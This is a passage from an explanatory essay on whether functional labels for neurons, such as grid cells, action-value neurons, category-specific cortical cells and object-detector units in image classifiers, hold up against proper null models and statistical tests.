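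Luo and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to estimate the viewer's position from the activity of the units. When they removed a large share of the units with the strongest place-cell properties and refitted the regression, the error hardly changed. Removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. The error rose more when they removed the units with the largest regression weights, but the remaining units still carried enough information to estimate position. The place-cell score was therefore a poor guide to which units mattered for decoding position.

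Referees objected that the study didn't look for grid cells, whose activity is harder to mistake for a response to a view. They said that it used looser criteria than animal studies do, and that the activity of most of its spatial units also depended on which way the viewer was facing, unlike that of many place cells in the brain. One referee added that reading out a position isn't navigation. The networks didn't use the position for anything, so removing units could show only that the information was spread widely, not whether navigating animals rely on their place cells.

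Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null model, not a model of the brain. Before claiming that a cell type has a special role, researchers should check whether it also appears in a system without that role. That seems right, although a referee pointed out that the next step is to measure whether real cells do better than the null, which the study didn't do. Another reply was that "place cell" only describes where a cell fires and needn't imply a purpose. The study doesn't undermine the label if it is read that way, but the label then explains much less.

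### Why the category may still be real

The best evidence that grid cells are a natural group is that they come in modules. Cells in one module share nearly the same lattice spacing and orientation, and the spacing jumps from one module to the next instead of growing smoothly. A cutoff on the grid score couldn't easily create these jumps, because the score measures how regular a lattice is, not how widely spaced.

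The lattices of the cells in a module also shift and rotate together when the animal enters a new room, so two cells that fired in the same places as each other in the old room usually do so in the new one. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, extended this idea to place cells, whose firing locations seem to move at random when an animal changes rooms. Their model predicted that place cells would keep some of their relation to the grid, and they found this in simultaneously recorded place and grid cells.

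These relations can persist even when blocking activity in the hippocampus disrupts the grid pattern. preLights' *During hippocampal inactivation grid cells maintain their synchrony* describes a reanalysis of such recordings in which pairs of grid cells continued to fire in step. A cell could therefore fail the grid score and still belong to the same group of cells that fire together.

Disease may also affect grid cells separately from their neighbours. Ying and colleagues recorded from mice with a genetic model of early Alzheimer's disease. In the older mice, the grid cells had less regular and less stable lattices than in healthy mice of the same age, while the other spatial cells in the region seemed unaffected. The selection rules complicate this comparison. A badly damaged grid cell would score below the 0.54 cutoff and no longer count as a grid cell, which would hide some of the damage.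 Cells without a lattice counted as spatial only if their maps were similar in both halves of the session, so unstable ones were excluded. The place cells in the hippocampus are a fairer comparison, because Ying and colleagues selected them by firing rate, and they were also stable.

If grid cells are a group because of how they fire together, a researcher could use the grid score to find candidates and then check whether each one shares its spacing and timing with others. Weber and Sprekeler do something similar on a small scale. When a cell's map is too noisy to show its spacing, they use the spacing of cells with clearer maps in the same module. The check requires simultaneous recordings of several cells from one module, so it can't confirm a label based on a single cell.

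## Action-value neurons: a significance test that finds too many

An "action-value neuron" is supposed to track how much reward an animal expects from one particular action, such as turning left, whether or not the animal then chooses it. Most of the claims concern the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn which actions lead to reward. A grid cell's lattice is often visible on a map of its firing, but an action-value neuron has no such visible pattern, so the label depends entirely on a significance test.

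### From rewards to a t-value

In a typical experiment, an animal chooses again and again between two options that give a reward with different probabilities. The probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change, so the animal has to keep learning. Researchers can't observe the values in the animal's head, so they estimate them from its choices and rewards, usually with a model called Q-learning. If the animal chooses action i on trial t and receives reward R (1 or 0), the model updates the value of that action by

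Qᵢ(t+1) = Qᵢ(t) + α(R(t) − Qᵢ(t))

and leaves the other value alone. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. The model chooses action 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))), so a larger β makes it favour the better option more consistently. Researchers pick the α and β that best fit the animal's choices.

They then regress the neuron's spike count s on both values:

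s(t) = b₀ + b₁Q₁(t) + b₂Q₂(t) + error.

Dividing a coefficient by its standard error gives a t-value. If a neuron is unrelated to a value, the t-value should fall outside ±2 only about 5% of the time. A neuron that passes this cutoff for exactly one value is labeled an action-value neuron. If it passes for both values and the coefficients have the same sign, it is labeled a "state" neuron, which tracks how good the situation is overall. If the signs are opposite, it is labeled a "policy" neuron, which tracks the tendency to choose one action over the other. With two values to test, about 9.5% of unrelated neurons should get the action-value label by chance. Published studies found that 12–40% of striatal neurons correlated with an action value, depending on the significance threshold.

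### Neurons that only drift

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tried the test on simulated neurons with no connection to any task. Each neuron began at 2.5 spikes per second, and its rate changed on every trial by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over an average session of 174 trials, the rate would drift by about 1.3 spikes per second. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired these "random-walk" neurons with action values from unrelated simulated sessions, and did the same with real neurons from other experiments.

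| Neurons | Connection to the values tested | Labelled action-value |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated action-value neurons | Each tracks one value | 42% |
| Simulated random-walk neurons | None | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing another task | None | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats hearing tones | None | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, paired with simulated values | None | 43% |

The basal ganglia are a group of brain structures that includes the striatum. The rats were learning from rewards when their neurons were recorded, but the values in the regression came from simulated sessions that the rats never experienced.

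The cutoff of 2 is right only if the trials are independent. A drifting firing rate stays high or low for many trials in a row, and so does an estimated value, because learning changes it gradually. If both happen to be high in the first half of a session and low in the second, the test treats something closer to a single coincidence as 174 independent trials.

The size of the problem depends on how long each series stays correlated with itself. For two unrelated series in a long recording, the variance of their correlation exceeds what the test assumes by a factor of about

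1 + 2 Σₖ rₖqₖ,

where rₖ is the correlation between the neuron's spike counts k trials apart, and qₖ is the same for the value. Suppose the spike counts on neighbouring trials have a correlation of only 0.19, but this falls by just 5% with each further trial. If the correlation for the value starts at 0.95 and fades at the same rate, the factor is 4.7. An unrelated neuron then passes the cutoff for that value about 36% of the time. If the neuron's correlation also starts at 0.19 but halves with each further trial, it passes about 12% of the time. A weak correlation can therefore do a lot of harm if it lasts.

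Longer experiments don't help. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false labels did not fall. For a random walk, it should rise as trials are added, because the test counts every extra trial as new evidence and so accepts smaller and smaller coefficients. Requiring a large effect doesn't help either. In reply to a reviewer, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein checked how much of each neuron's variance the values explained, and found that they explained more in the random-walk neurons than in the real action-value neurons.

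Some researchers had already worried about drift, and one precaution they took was to repeat each block and exclude any neuron that fired differently in two identical blocks. With the cutoffs used for this check, about 2% of unrelated neurons should have received the action-value label. Instead, 18% of random-walk neurons received it, along with 12% of neurons in motor cortex, 5% in auditory cortex and 9% in the basal ganglia.

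### Using other sessions as the comparison

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed using behaviour from other days to set a separate cutoff for each neuron. They regress the neuron's spike counts on the action values from its own session, and then on those from every other session. The neuron can't have been tracking values from a different day, so the t-values from the other sessions show what its drift can produce by coincidence. They label it an action-value neuron only if the t-value from its own session is more extreme than 95% of the others.

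This session-permutation test keeps every sequence of trials in order. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) uses a version of it, with the null hypothesis that the full history of neural activity in a session is independent of the full sequence of behaviour. This hypothesis does not require one trial to be independent of the next.

In simulations, the test removed the excess of false labels but also missed some true ones. Two simulated neurons that tracked an action value had t-values of 4.05 and 3.05. Both passed the usual cutoff, but only the first passed the new one. The test labelled 29% of the action-value neurons, compared with 42% under the usual cutoff, and about 10% of the random-walk neurons, which is the chance level.

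Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied the permutation test to Ito and Doya's recordings from the rat basal ganglia, this time with the values from the rats' own sessions. Ito and Doya had reported action-value neurons in these recordings. At a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, the standard regression labeled 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons, and the permutation test labeled 3.6%. About 2% should pass by chance. It's hard to say whether the remaining excess means anything, because the analysis counted each neuron once for each of three phases of the task.

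Reviewers objected that the recordings came from the ventral (lower) striatum and a neighbouring structure, where Ito and Doya had found few action-value neurons, rather than from the dorsal (upper) striatum, where other groups had found more. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not reanalyse the dorsal recordings because the raw data weren't public. The reviewers also worried that the test missed about 70% of the real action-value neurons in the simulations. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein answered that the standard test already missed about 60%, and that any neuron involved in a task should at least match its own session better than others.

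It seems reasonable to require that a neuron pass this test before labeling it. But a noisy neuron can carry the signal and still fail, so the ventral striatum result is better evidence against the old labels than against the existence of action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein say much the same, and conclude that settling the question will take new experiments.

### A different variable with the same label

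Even a neuron that responds to the task may not be tracking an action's value, because an animal could learn without computing such values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that stores a single number W and chooses action 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−W)). A reward changes W to make the action just taken more likely, and a missing reward makes that action less likely. They simulated neurons whose firing followed this probability, which is the learner's policy, and then fitted a Q-learning model to the learner's choices, as an experimenter would.

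When the learner favours action 1, the fitted Q₁ tends to be high and the fitted Q₂ low. The neurons should therefore correlate with both values, with opposite signs, and be classed as policy neurons. Only 14% were classed this way, while another 38% passed the cutoff for exactly one value and were labelled action-value neurons.

The mistake is to treat a correlation that misses the significance cutoff as no correlation. Suppose a policy neuron has a 40% chance of passing each of the two tests, independently. It passes both 16% of the time and exactly one 48% of the time, so it is three times as likely to get the wrong label as the right one. Many studies add the animal's choice to the regression to guard against this, but in the simulation that only reduced false labels from 38% to 36%.

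A better test uses the sum of the two values. The covariance of Q₁ + Q₂ with Q₁ − Q₂ is Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂), which is zero if the two values vary equally. A neuron that follows the difference should then be uncorrelated with the sum, while a neuron that follows Q₁ alone should correlate with both, since Q₁ is half the sum plus half the difference. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an experiment in which coloured cues signalled different pairs of reward probabilities, mixed at random from trial to trial so that drift could not interfere. They classified a neuron as an action-value neuron only if it correlated significantly with both the sum and the difference of the programmed probabilities. 32% of the action-value neurons, 5% of the policy neurons and 0.2% of the random-walk neurons met this criterion.

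The design needs animals that have finished learning, so it doesn't suit researchers who want to study values as they change. It also doesn't settle what counts as an action-value neuron. A neuron that responds to 0.9Q₁ + 0.4Q₂ should correlate with both the sum and the difference. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that whether to call it an action-value neuron is a matter of choice, and suggest that the spread of t-values across a whole population may be more useful than classifying each neuron.

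### The reply from larger recordings

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed their earlier recordings, including some from the dorsal striatum. In the main data, 27 rats chose between the two arms of a maze for water. The researchers analyzed 2,613 neurons from three parts of the striatum, four areas of the frontal cortex and the hippocampus, counting spikes in the last two seconds before a rat could set off.

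They used four corrected tests. One was session permutation, and another replaced the other sessions with "pseudosessions", which are simulated sessions from a learning model fitted to the same animal. The last two instead split each neuron's sequence of spike counts into fast and slow waves, shifted the waves at random and added them back together. The resulting sequence drifts about as much as the original but no longer lines up with the behaviour.

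Three of the tests found significantly more action-value neurons than the 5% expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation gave somewhat lower shares, but still above chance in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and parts of the striatum. So drift can't explain all of the earlier findings.

A share of neurons can be significantly above chance and still be small. Among the 782 neurons from the orbitofrontal cortex, between 6% and 7% passing the test would be significant. Among the 68 from the ventral striatum, 8 would have to pass, or 12%. If 10% of an area's neurons pass when 5% would pass by chance, about half of the labels could be false. The result is strong evidence that these areas carry information related to action values, but weaker evidence about any particular neuron.

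Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation is too strict for their data. The better arm always switched sides between blocks, and the blocks were of similar length, so the values in different sessions often moved together or in opposite directions. A real action-value neuron would then also correlate with values from other sessions, which raises its cutoff. But they also suggest why the pseudosessions might be too lenient: the learning model may leave out a slow change that recurs in every session, such as a loss of motivation, which session permutation would account for.

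Shin and colleagues also checked for false labels under fairly mild conditions. All four tests gave about 5% false labels on simulated neurons, but the underlying firing rate of these neurons kept only 80% of its deviation from one trial to the next. Even the ordinary t-test mislabelled just over 10% of them, compared with 42% in the random-walk simulation. The simulated neurons matched the real ones in the average correlation between neighbouring trials (0.19). But Shin and colleagues told reviewers that real neurons seemed to drift on many time scales at once, which they had not managed to reproduce. The wave-shifting tests should still work when drift is slower, because they start from each real neuron's own pattern, but the simulations didn't show this.

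In their reply, Shin and colleagues concede more about which variable the neurons track. Across brain areas, 26–63% of the neurons that passed the test for an action value also passed it for the sum of the two values, and 13–43% passed it for the difference. At most 23% passed for an action value alone, and in at least one area none did. In five of the eight rat areas, the sum and difference were more strongly represented than the individual values. Shin and colleagues conclude that the neurons probably have mixed selectivity, with weights that vary continuously from cell to cell. They also agree with a reviewer that a simple linear regression can't adequately sort individual neurons into action-value, policy and other types. "Action-value neuron" is therefore a doubtful name for most of these cells, even though many of the areas carry action-value signals.

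### Matching the null distribution to the data

A neuron's t-value of 3.05 was high enough to label it an action-value neuron when the comparison was with independent trials, but not when it was with other sessions. A significance cutoff is reliable only if the null distribution is right for the data, and that depends on how the data were generated.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several methods on simulated drifting signals and got the best results from pseudosessions and session permutation. But the pseudosession method only works if the experimenter generated one of the signals at random, such as a sequence of stimuli, and can draw new sequences from the same random process. Experimenters can't do this for an animal's action values, so Shin and colleagues had to rely on a model of the animal.

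*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) therefore uses a different null distribution for each of three kinds of variable: the side on which a stimulus appears, which doesn't depend on the animal; choices and rewards; and continuous movements, such as the speed of a wheel that the animal turns. Tests on artificial networks need the same care. Significance tests usually assume independent observations, as the post *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* points out, and neighbouring tokens in a text are no more independent than neighbouring trials in a maze.

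## Mixed selectivity: do cortical neurons fall into functional categories?

If most cortical neurons mix variables in continuously varying proportions, as Shin and colleagues concluded about the neurons they studied, a better significance test won't justify a label such as "choice neuron", because no separate group of cells fits it. Neuroscientists disagree strongly about whether most neurons are mixed in this way. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a 2023 conference session where one side cited cells tuned to a single variable, such as direction of movement, and the other side called those cells exceptions.

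### Two ways of mixing

Suppose an animal sees shapes that are either red or blue and either circles or squares, and four of its neurons fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

| Neuron | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (colour) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Pure (shape) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Linear mixed | 15 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

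The linear mixed neuron adds the separate effects of colour and shape. Red adds 10 spikes whatever the shape, and a square adds 5 whatever the colour. In the nonlinear neuron, the effect of colour depends on the shape. An experimenter who showed it only squares would call it a "red neuron", and one who showed it only circles would find no response to colour. A similar problem arises when one attention head in a language model does several unrelated jobs.

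Now suppose the animal should press a lever for a red circle or a blue square, but not for a red square or a blue circle. This is an exclusive-or task, because neither colour nor shape alone helps to find the right answer. A linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of firing rates with a threshold, can't solve it using the first three neurons. For each neuron, the rates for the two lever stimuli have the same sum as the rates for the other two (30, 30 and 25 for the three neurons). The same is true of any weighted sum of these neurons, so the two lever stimuli can't both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it.

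For the nonlinear neuron, the two sums are 10 and 25. If the readout adds the colour and shape neurons and subtracts twice the nonlinear one, the result is 20 for both lever shapes, 0 for the red square and 10 for the blue circle. A threshold of 15 then solves the task.

With two two-valued variables, there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules, and a linear readout of pure neurons can follow all but exclusive-or and its negation. With four such variables, it can follow only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible rules. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) explain the advantage of nonlinear mixing by dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a population's activity varies. The first three neurons in the table give two dimensions, and the nonlinear one adds a third, the maximum for four stimuli.

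It is less clear how much nonlinear mixing real neurons do. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a 2022 review, describes purely linear mixing as marginal in recordings. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear mixing in either area.

### Monkeys remembering pictures and rats judging rates

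In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues looked for high dimensionality in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and had to remember the pictures and their order. They then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or looked at the two pictures in the original order. Rigotti and colleagues divided the task's conditions into two groups in many arbitrary ways and counted how many of these divisions a linear readout could learn. The dimensionality inferred from this count was close to the maximum when the monkeys responded correctly. It fell when they made mistakes, even though a readout could still identify the pictures. This is consistent with monkeys needing the extra dimensions to do the task, but lapses of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop.

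They also removed every cell's individual preference for one aspect of the task and could still decode that aspect from the whole population. This result is a bigger problem for functional labels, because a researcher who scored the cells one at a time would have labelled none of them for that aspect.

This mixing might come from random wiring, in which each cell receives arbitrary inputs from cells that represent the task's variables. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) compared such a model with prefrontal recordings from a similar picture task and found that it only partly explained the mixing. The model matched the recordings better when a simple learning rule adjusted its connections.

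Neurons with mixed selectivity can still fall into categories. For example, a region could contain three groups of neurons, with all the neurons in a group sharing the same nonlinear mixture of variables. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the question of whether neurons mix variables from the question of whether they do so in a few standard ways.

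In 2014, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland tested whether neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats fall into functional categories. The rats judged whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow, and answered by going left or right. The researchers measured the angles between each neuron's response profile during the task and the most similar profiles of other neurons. If the neurons belonged to groups, these angles should be smaller than in a random cloud of points. The researchers found no evidence of groups. A cell's preference for left or right did little to predict whether it preferred clicks or flashes.

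### How a clustering test works

Later tests work the same way. Each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its responses to different conditions or variables, so the neurons in the table would be four points in a four-dimensional space. If neurons fall into categories, those in the same category should form a clump, with few points between clumps.

An algorithm such as k-means can divide the points into any chosen number of clusters, whether or not the clusters are real. To measure how well separated they are, researchers often use the silhouette score. For each neuron it is

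s = (b − a)/max(a, b),

where a is the neuron's average distance to the others in its own cluster and b is its distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that the neuron is on a boundary.

Data without clusters can still have a high average silhouette score. Splitting a single bell curve at its middle, for example, gives an average of about 0.55, and a long, thin cloud in many dimensions gives a similar result. The score therefore needs to be compared with a null distribution made from random clouds with the same shape as the data but no clusters.

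### Recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex

The largest test so far is reported in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a preprint with Liam Paninski and Stefano Fusi as senior authors. It has since appeared in *Nature* under a new title, on 15 July 2026 according to *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*. Posani presented the same main conclusion in an April 2026 talk, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*.

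The preprint covers 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that all used the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to bring the pattern to the centre. The pattern appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others.

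Posani and colleagues used a regression to estimate how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables: the type of block, the pattern's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. They excluded neurons whose activity the regression predicted little better than the average for each task condition. In each region, they then ran k-means on the remaining neurons' eight-number profiles and computed the silhouette score. For the null distribution, they repeatedly drew the same number of points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real profiles.

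In the primary visual cortex, k-means found five clusters that looked convincing when plotted, but three of them were also visible in a random sample from the null, which has no clusters. The region still passed the test because its score was higher than the null scores. A prefrontal region had similar-looking clusters, but its score was not high enough to pass.

Only three regions passed after correction for the number of tests: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the part of the primary touch cortex that represents the upper limb. Clustering tended to decrease from sensory regions to those higher in the cortical hierarchy (rank correlation −0.63), which is ordered by anatomical connections. The trend was almost the same (−0.62) when neurons were described by their average firing in 16 combinations of conditions instead of by regression.

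Posani and colleagues tested only about 20 of the 43 regions, because they required at least 50 usable neurons in a region. Correcting for 20 tests requires a p-value below 0.0025 in each region, so a region with mild clustering and few neurons could easily miss that threshold.

The exception for sensory areas is also narrower than some summaries suggest. Five of the six parts of the primary touch cortex that had enough neurons for the test failed it, although *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes neurons in primary sensory areas as specialised.

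Even in the regions that passed, the clusters weren't well separated and didn't correspond to single variables. In the primary visual cortex, the variables that mattered most for the clusters were block type, whisker movement, contrast and choice. In the auditory cortex they were reward and whisker movement, so "visual neuron" and "auditory neuron" would be poor names for these groups.

Also, passing the test shows only that the points have more cluster-like structure than a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. A single irregular cloud of points might pass too, much as a single population of V1 cells can produce two peaks in F1/F0.

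### Structure between regions

Clusters reappeared when Posani and colleagues combined neurons from several regions that had not shown clusters on their own. The combined somatomotor regions scored about 7 standard deviations above the null average, and the medial regions about 5. The whole cortex also showed clusters, but the combined prefrontal regions and the combined lateral regions did not. Regions with stronger anatomical connections to each other had more similar average profiles (rank correlation 0.45). A label for a region, such as "responds mostly to movement", may therefore be more reliable than the same label for one of its neurons.

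Part of this result could come from sample size. A larger sample makes any departure from the null easier to detect, so pooling could reveal weak structure that was already present within each region. But the pooled prefrontal and lateral regions showed no detectable departure, which suggests that sample size isn't the whole explanation. A comparison with the same number of neurons at every scale would separate the effect of sample size from the effect of scale.

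### Does flexibility explain the lack of clusters?

Posani and colleagues connect clustering to the earlier argument about dimensionality. If every neuron in a cluster responded identically, k clusters would act like k large neurons and the activity could have at most k dimensions. For randomly placed clusters, they derived a maximum dimensionality of

M·k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²),

where M is the number of conditions and σ measures how much neurons in the same cluster differ. With 16 conditions and four clusters of identical neurons (σ = 0), the maximum is about 3.0. If σ is 1, it rises to 7.8. The recordings fit this pattern, since regions with weaker clustering had higher dimensionality (rank correlation −0.75).

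The need for flexible readouts may not explain why most regions lack categories. The researchers also took the conditions that each region's activity distinguished, split them into two equal groups in many ways, and measured how often a linear readout could decode the split. (The table of shapes has three such splits, and pure neurons support two of them.) In almost every region, including the clustered primary visual cortex, a linear readout could decode at least about 90% of the splits.

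Success meant an accuracy of at least 65%, a fairly lenient standard given that guessing would give 50%. The number of distinguishable conditions also varied by region, from 5 to all 16, and tended to be higher further up the hierarchy. But the result shows that a region can have some clusters and still support many different readouts, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why most regions have no clusters. Anne Churchland, who helped produce the recordings, offers a simpler explanation in The Transmitter, which is that a brain with less structure is easier to build because its nerve fibres don't need precise targets.

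### Evidence for specialised frontal neurons

Most of the evidence that cortical neurons do fall into functional categories comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in judging rewards. For *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (*Nature*, 2019), Hirokawa and colleagues trained rats on a task that combined odour judgements with rewards of different sizes. They clustered the neurons by their responses without deciding in advance which variables to look for. The neurons formed distinct groups, and each group's response profile matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as decision confidence.

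They also identified neurons that send signals to the striatum and found that these carried a single decision variable. A cell's target, like a V1 cell's layer, does not depend on how researchers score its responses, so this finding is better evidence for a category than the clusters alone.

Hocker and colleagues (2021), in *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice*, found five clusters of neurons in the rat lateral orbitofrontal cortex, whether they grouped the neurons by the time course of their firing or by their average responses to task variables. Only one cluster carried information about earlier rewards just before the rat chose, but all five carried information about the current choice and about whether a reward arrived. So these neurons fall into groups, but it would be wrong to name each group after one variable.

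Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*. They grouped neurons once by their responses alone and once by the variable that best explained each neuron's responses, then measured how well the two groupings agreed. The groupings should match if each neuron encodes a single variable.

### Why the studies disagree

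The clustering test probably isn't the main reason the results differ. Posani and colleagues modelled their null on Hirokawa and colleagues', so both groups compared their neurons with similar random data, though they measured clustering differently. Raposo and colleagues' method and its successor in Hirokawa and colleagues' 2019 paper use the angle between two response profiles, which ignores response strength. Posani and colleagues' silhouette score uses distance, so a strong choice neuron and a weak one can be far apart even if neither responds to anything else. A region of specialists with very different response strengths might therefore look less clustered by this measure. Running both tests on both sets of recordings would check this directly.

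Paninski attributes reports of specialised neurons to the recording method. He argues that these studies typically lower a single electrode into the brain and can miss quieter neighbours that respond to a range of things. The mouse recordings came from Neuropixels probes, which record many cells at once through many sites. That should reduce the bias, but Posani and colleagues excluded cells that fired less than once every two seconds on average, as well as those for which the regression barely improved on the simple averages. They found similar results with other cutoffs for the regression. They also ignored clusters made up mostly of neurons from one session, since such neurons can look alike just because they were recorded in the same animal on the same day.

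The task is a more convincing explanation. The eight variables in the mouse analysis did not include reward size or the animal's confidence, so the analysis could not directly separate neurons that track these quantities. Similarly, if the experimenter shows only squares from the table of shapes, the colour neuron and the nonlinear neuron both seem to prefer red. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that their mice were highly trained on one fairly simple task. They cite work on artificial networks that could solve simple tasks without clusters of specialised units but needed them for complex tasks.

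Some evidence also goes against this explanation. Benjamin Hayden, a neurosurgery researcher who was not involved in the mouse study, told The Transmitter that in a task with risky choices, his group had found a diverse population rather than a separate cluster of value neurons. Adding rewards to a task therefore doesn't guarantee that categories will appear.

The mouse study also provides little evidence about the orbitofrontal cortex. Only the ventrolateral part had enough neurons for the clustering test. The test found no clusters there, but one negative result from a different species and task is weak evidence against the groups found in rats. The case against categories is stronger for the cortex as a whole, where most of the regions tested showed no sign of them. Fusi advises other researchers not to reduce everything to the label they attach to neurons.

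One way to follow that advice is to repeat an analysis without the labels. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* for their earlier finding that different layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent different decision variables. The original analysis assigned exactly one variable to each neuron. The new one allowed several per neuron and used a regression that keeps only the variables needed. The differences between layers remained, so the finding holds whether or not the neurons fall into categories.

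## Object detectors in image classifiers

Neuroscientists can record only some of an animal's neurons, but every unit of an artificial network can be measured on every picture in a large dataset. This lets researchers check directly whether different selectivity scores give the same units the same labels. They ran an early test on "object detectors", units in image classifiers that seem to respond to one kind of object, such as lamps or buses.

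Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same small filter at every position in the picture and produces a map of activations. AlexNet, an early example, sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. Two further hidden layers, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 units each, and each of these units gives one number for the whole picture.

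### Three scores for one idea

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained to recognise places, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and showed online workers the part of each image that it responded to. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted, and about 60% of the units in each layer met the 75% cutoff. In the later layers many of the themes were objects, although nobody had trained the network to recognise objects.

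The class-conditional index compares averages instead:

(μ_in − μ_out)/(μ_in + μ_out),

where μ_in is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_out is its mean for all the other classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from the selectivity indices of neuroscience. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They set no cutoff, but a value of 0.9 sounds high, and it means that the average response to the preferred class is 19 times the average response to the rest.

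The third score uses the position of the object in the image. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled images with outlines of objects, parts, materials and other concepts. They counted a unit as active wherever its activation was in its top 0.5% over all images and positions. The overlap score is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one is true. A unit with an overlap above 0.04 counts as a detector, and its label is the concept with the highest overlap.

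The overlap can't get near 1 unless the concept and the unit's active area are about the same size, so even a cutoff as low as 0.04 can be demanding. Suppose a concept covers 5% of all the picture area and a unit is active on 0.5%. If the active area is entirely inside the concept, the overlap is still only 0.1. To reach 0.04, about 42% of the active area has to be on the concept, compared with 5% by chance. The same cutoff is much less demanding for a concept that covers 0.5% of the picture area, where about 8% of the active area is enough. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cutoff as unexplained and adds that even the best examples shown overlapped by only 30%.

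Bau and colleagues defended the cutoff by saying that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That supports using the cutoff to compare networks, which was their main purpose, but not to label a particular unit. To check the labels, they asked people whether each one described the image regions that activated its unit most. In the last convolutional layer of a place-recognising AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses the cutoff, applying it to directions in a network's activations and counting 407 interpretable detectors among 512.

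Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than other directions in a layer's activation space. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. A network can undo such a rotation exactly, so no information is lost, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Whatever the right cutoff is, the match between units and concepts depends on which directions are used.

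### How far the scores disagree

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several scores on the same units in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and analysed 5,210 units from conv5, fc6 and fc7. They computed precision without human raters, as the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that came from one ImageNet category. This is stricter than using human raters in one respect. A unit that responds to wheels could pass with human raters but would probably fail here, because cars, bicycles and tractors are in different categories.

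Of the 2,239 units analysed in fc7, 14 (fewer than 1%) had a precision above 0.9, while 1,487 (about two thirds) had a selectivity index above 0.9. The number of units a researcher would call highly selective therefore depends heavily on which measure they use.

The index overstates selectivity so much because many units do not respond to most images. If μ_out is close to zero, a few strong responses within a class can produce a high index. In an artificial example from Gale and colleagues, a unit that responds to only one image has an index of 1. In AlexNet, the hidden unit with the highest index (0.94) was fc7.31, but no category accounted for more than 11 of its top 100 images.

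A unit can have a high index for more than one class. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. Unit fc7.0 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among its top images was orangutans, so its label depends on which score is used.

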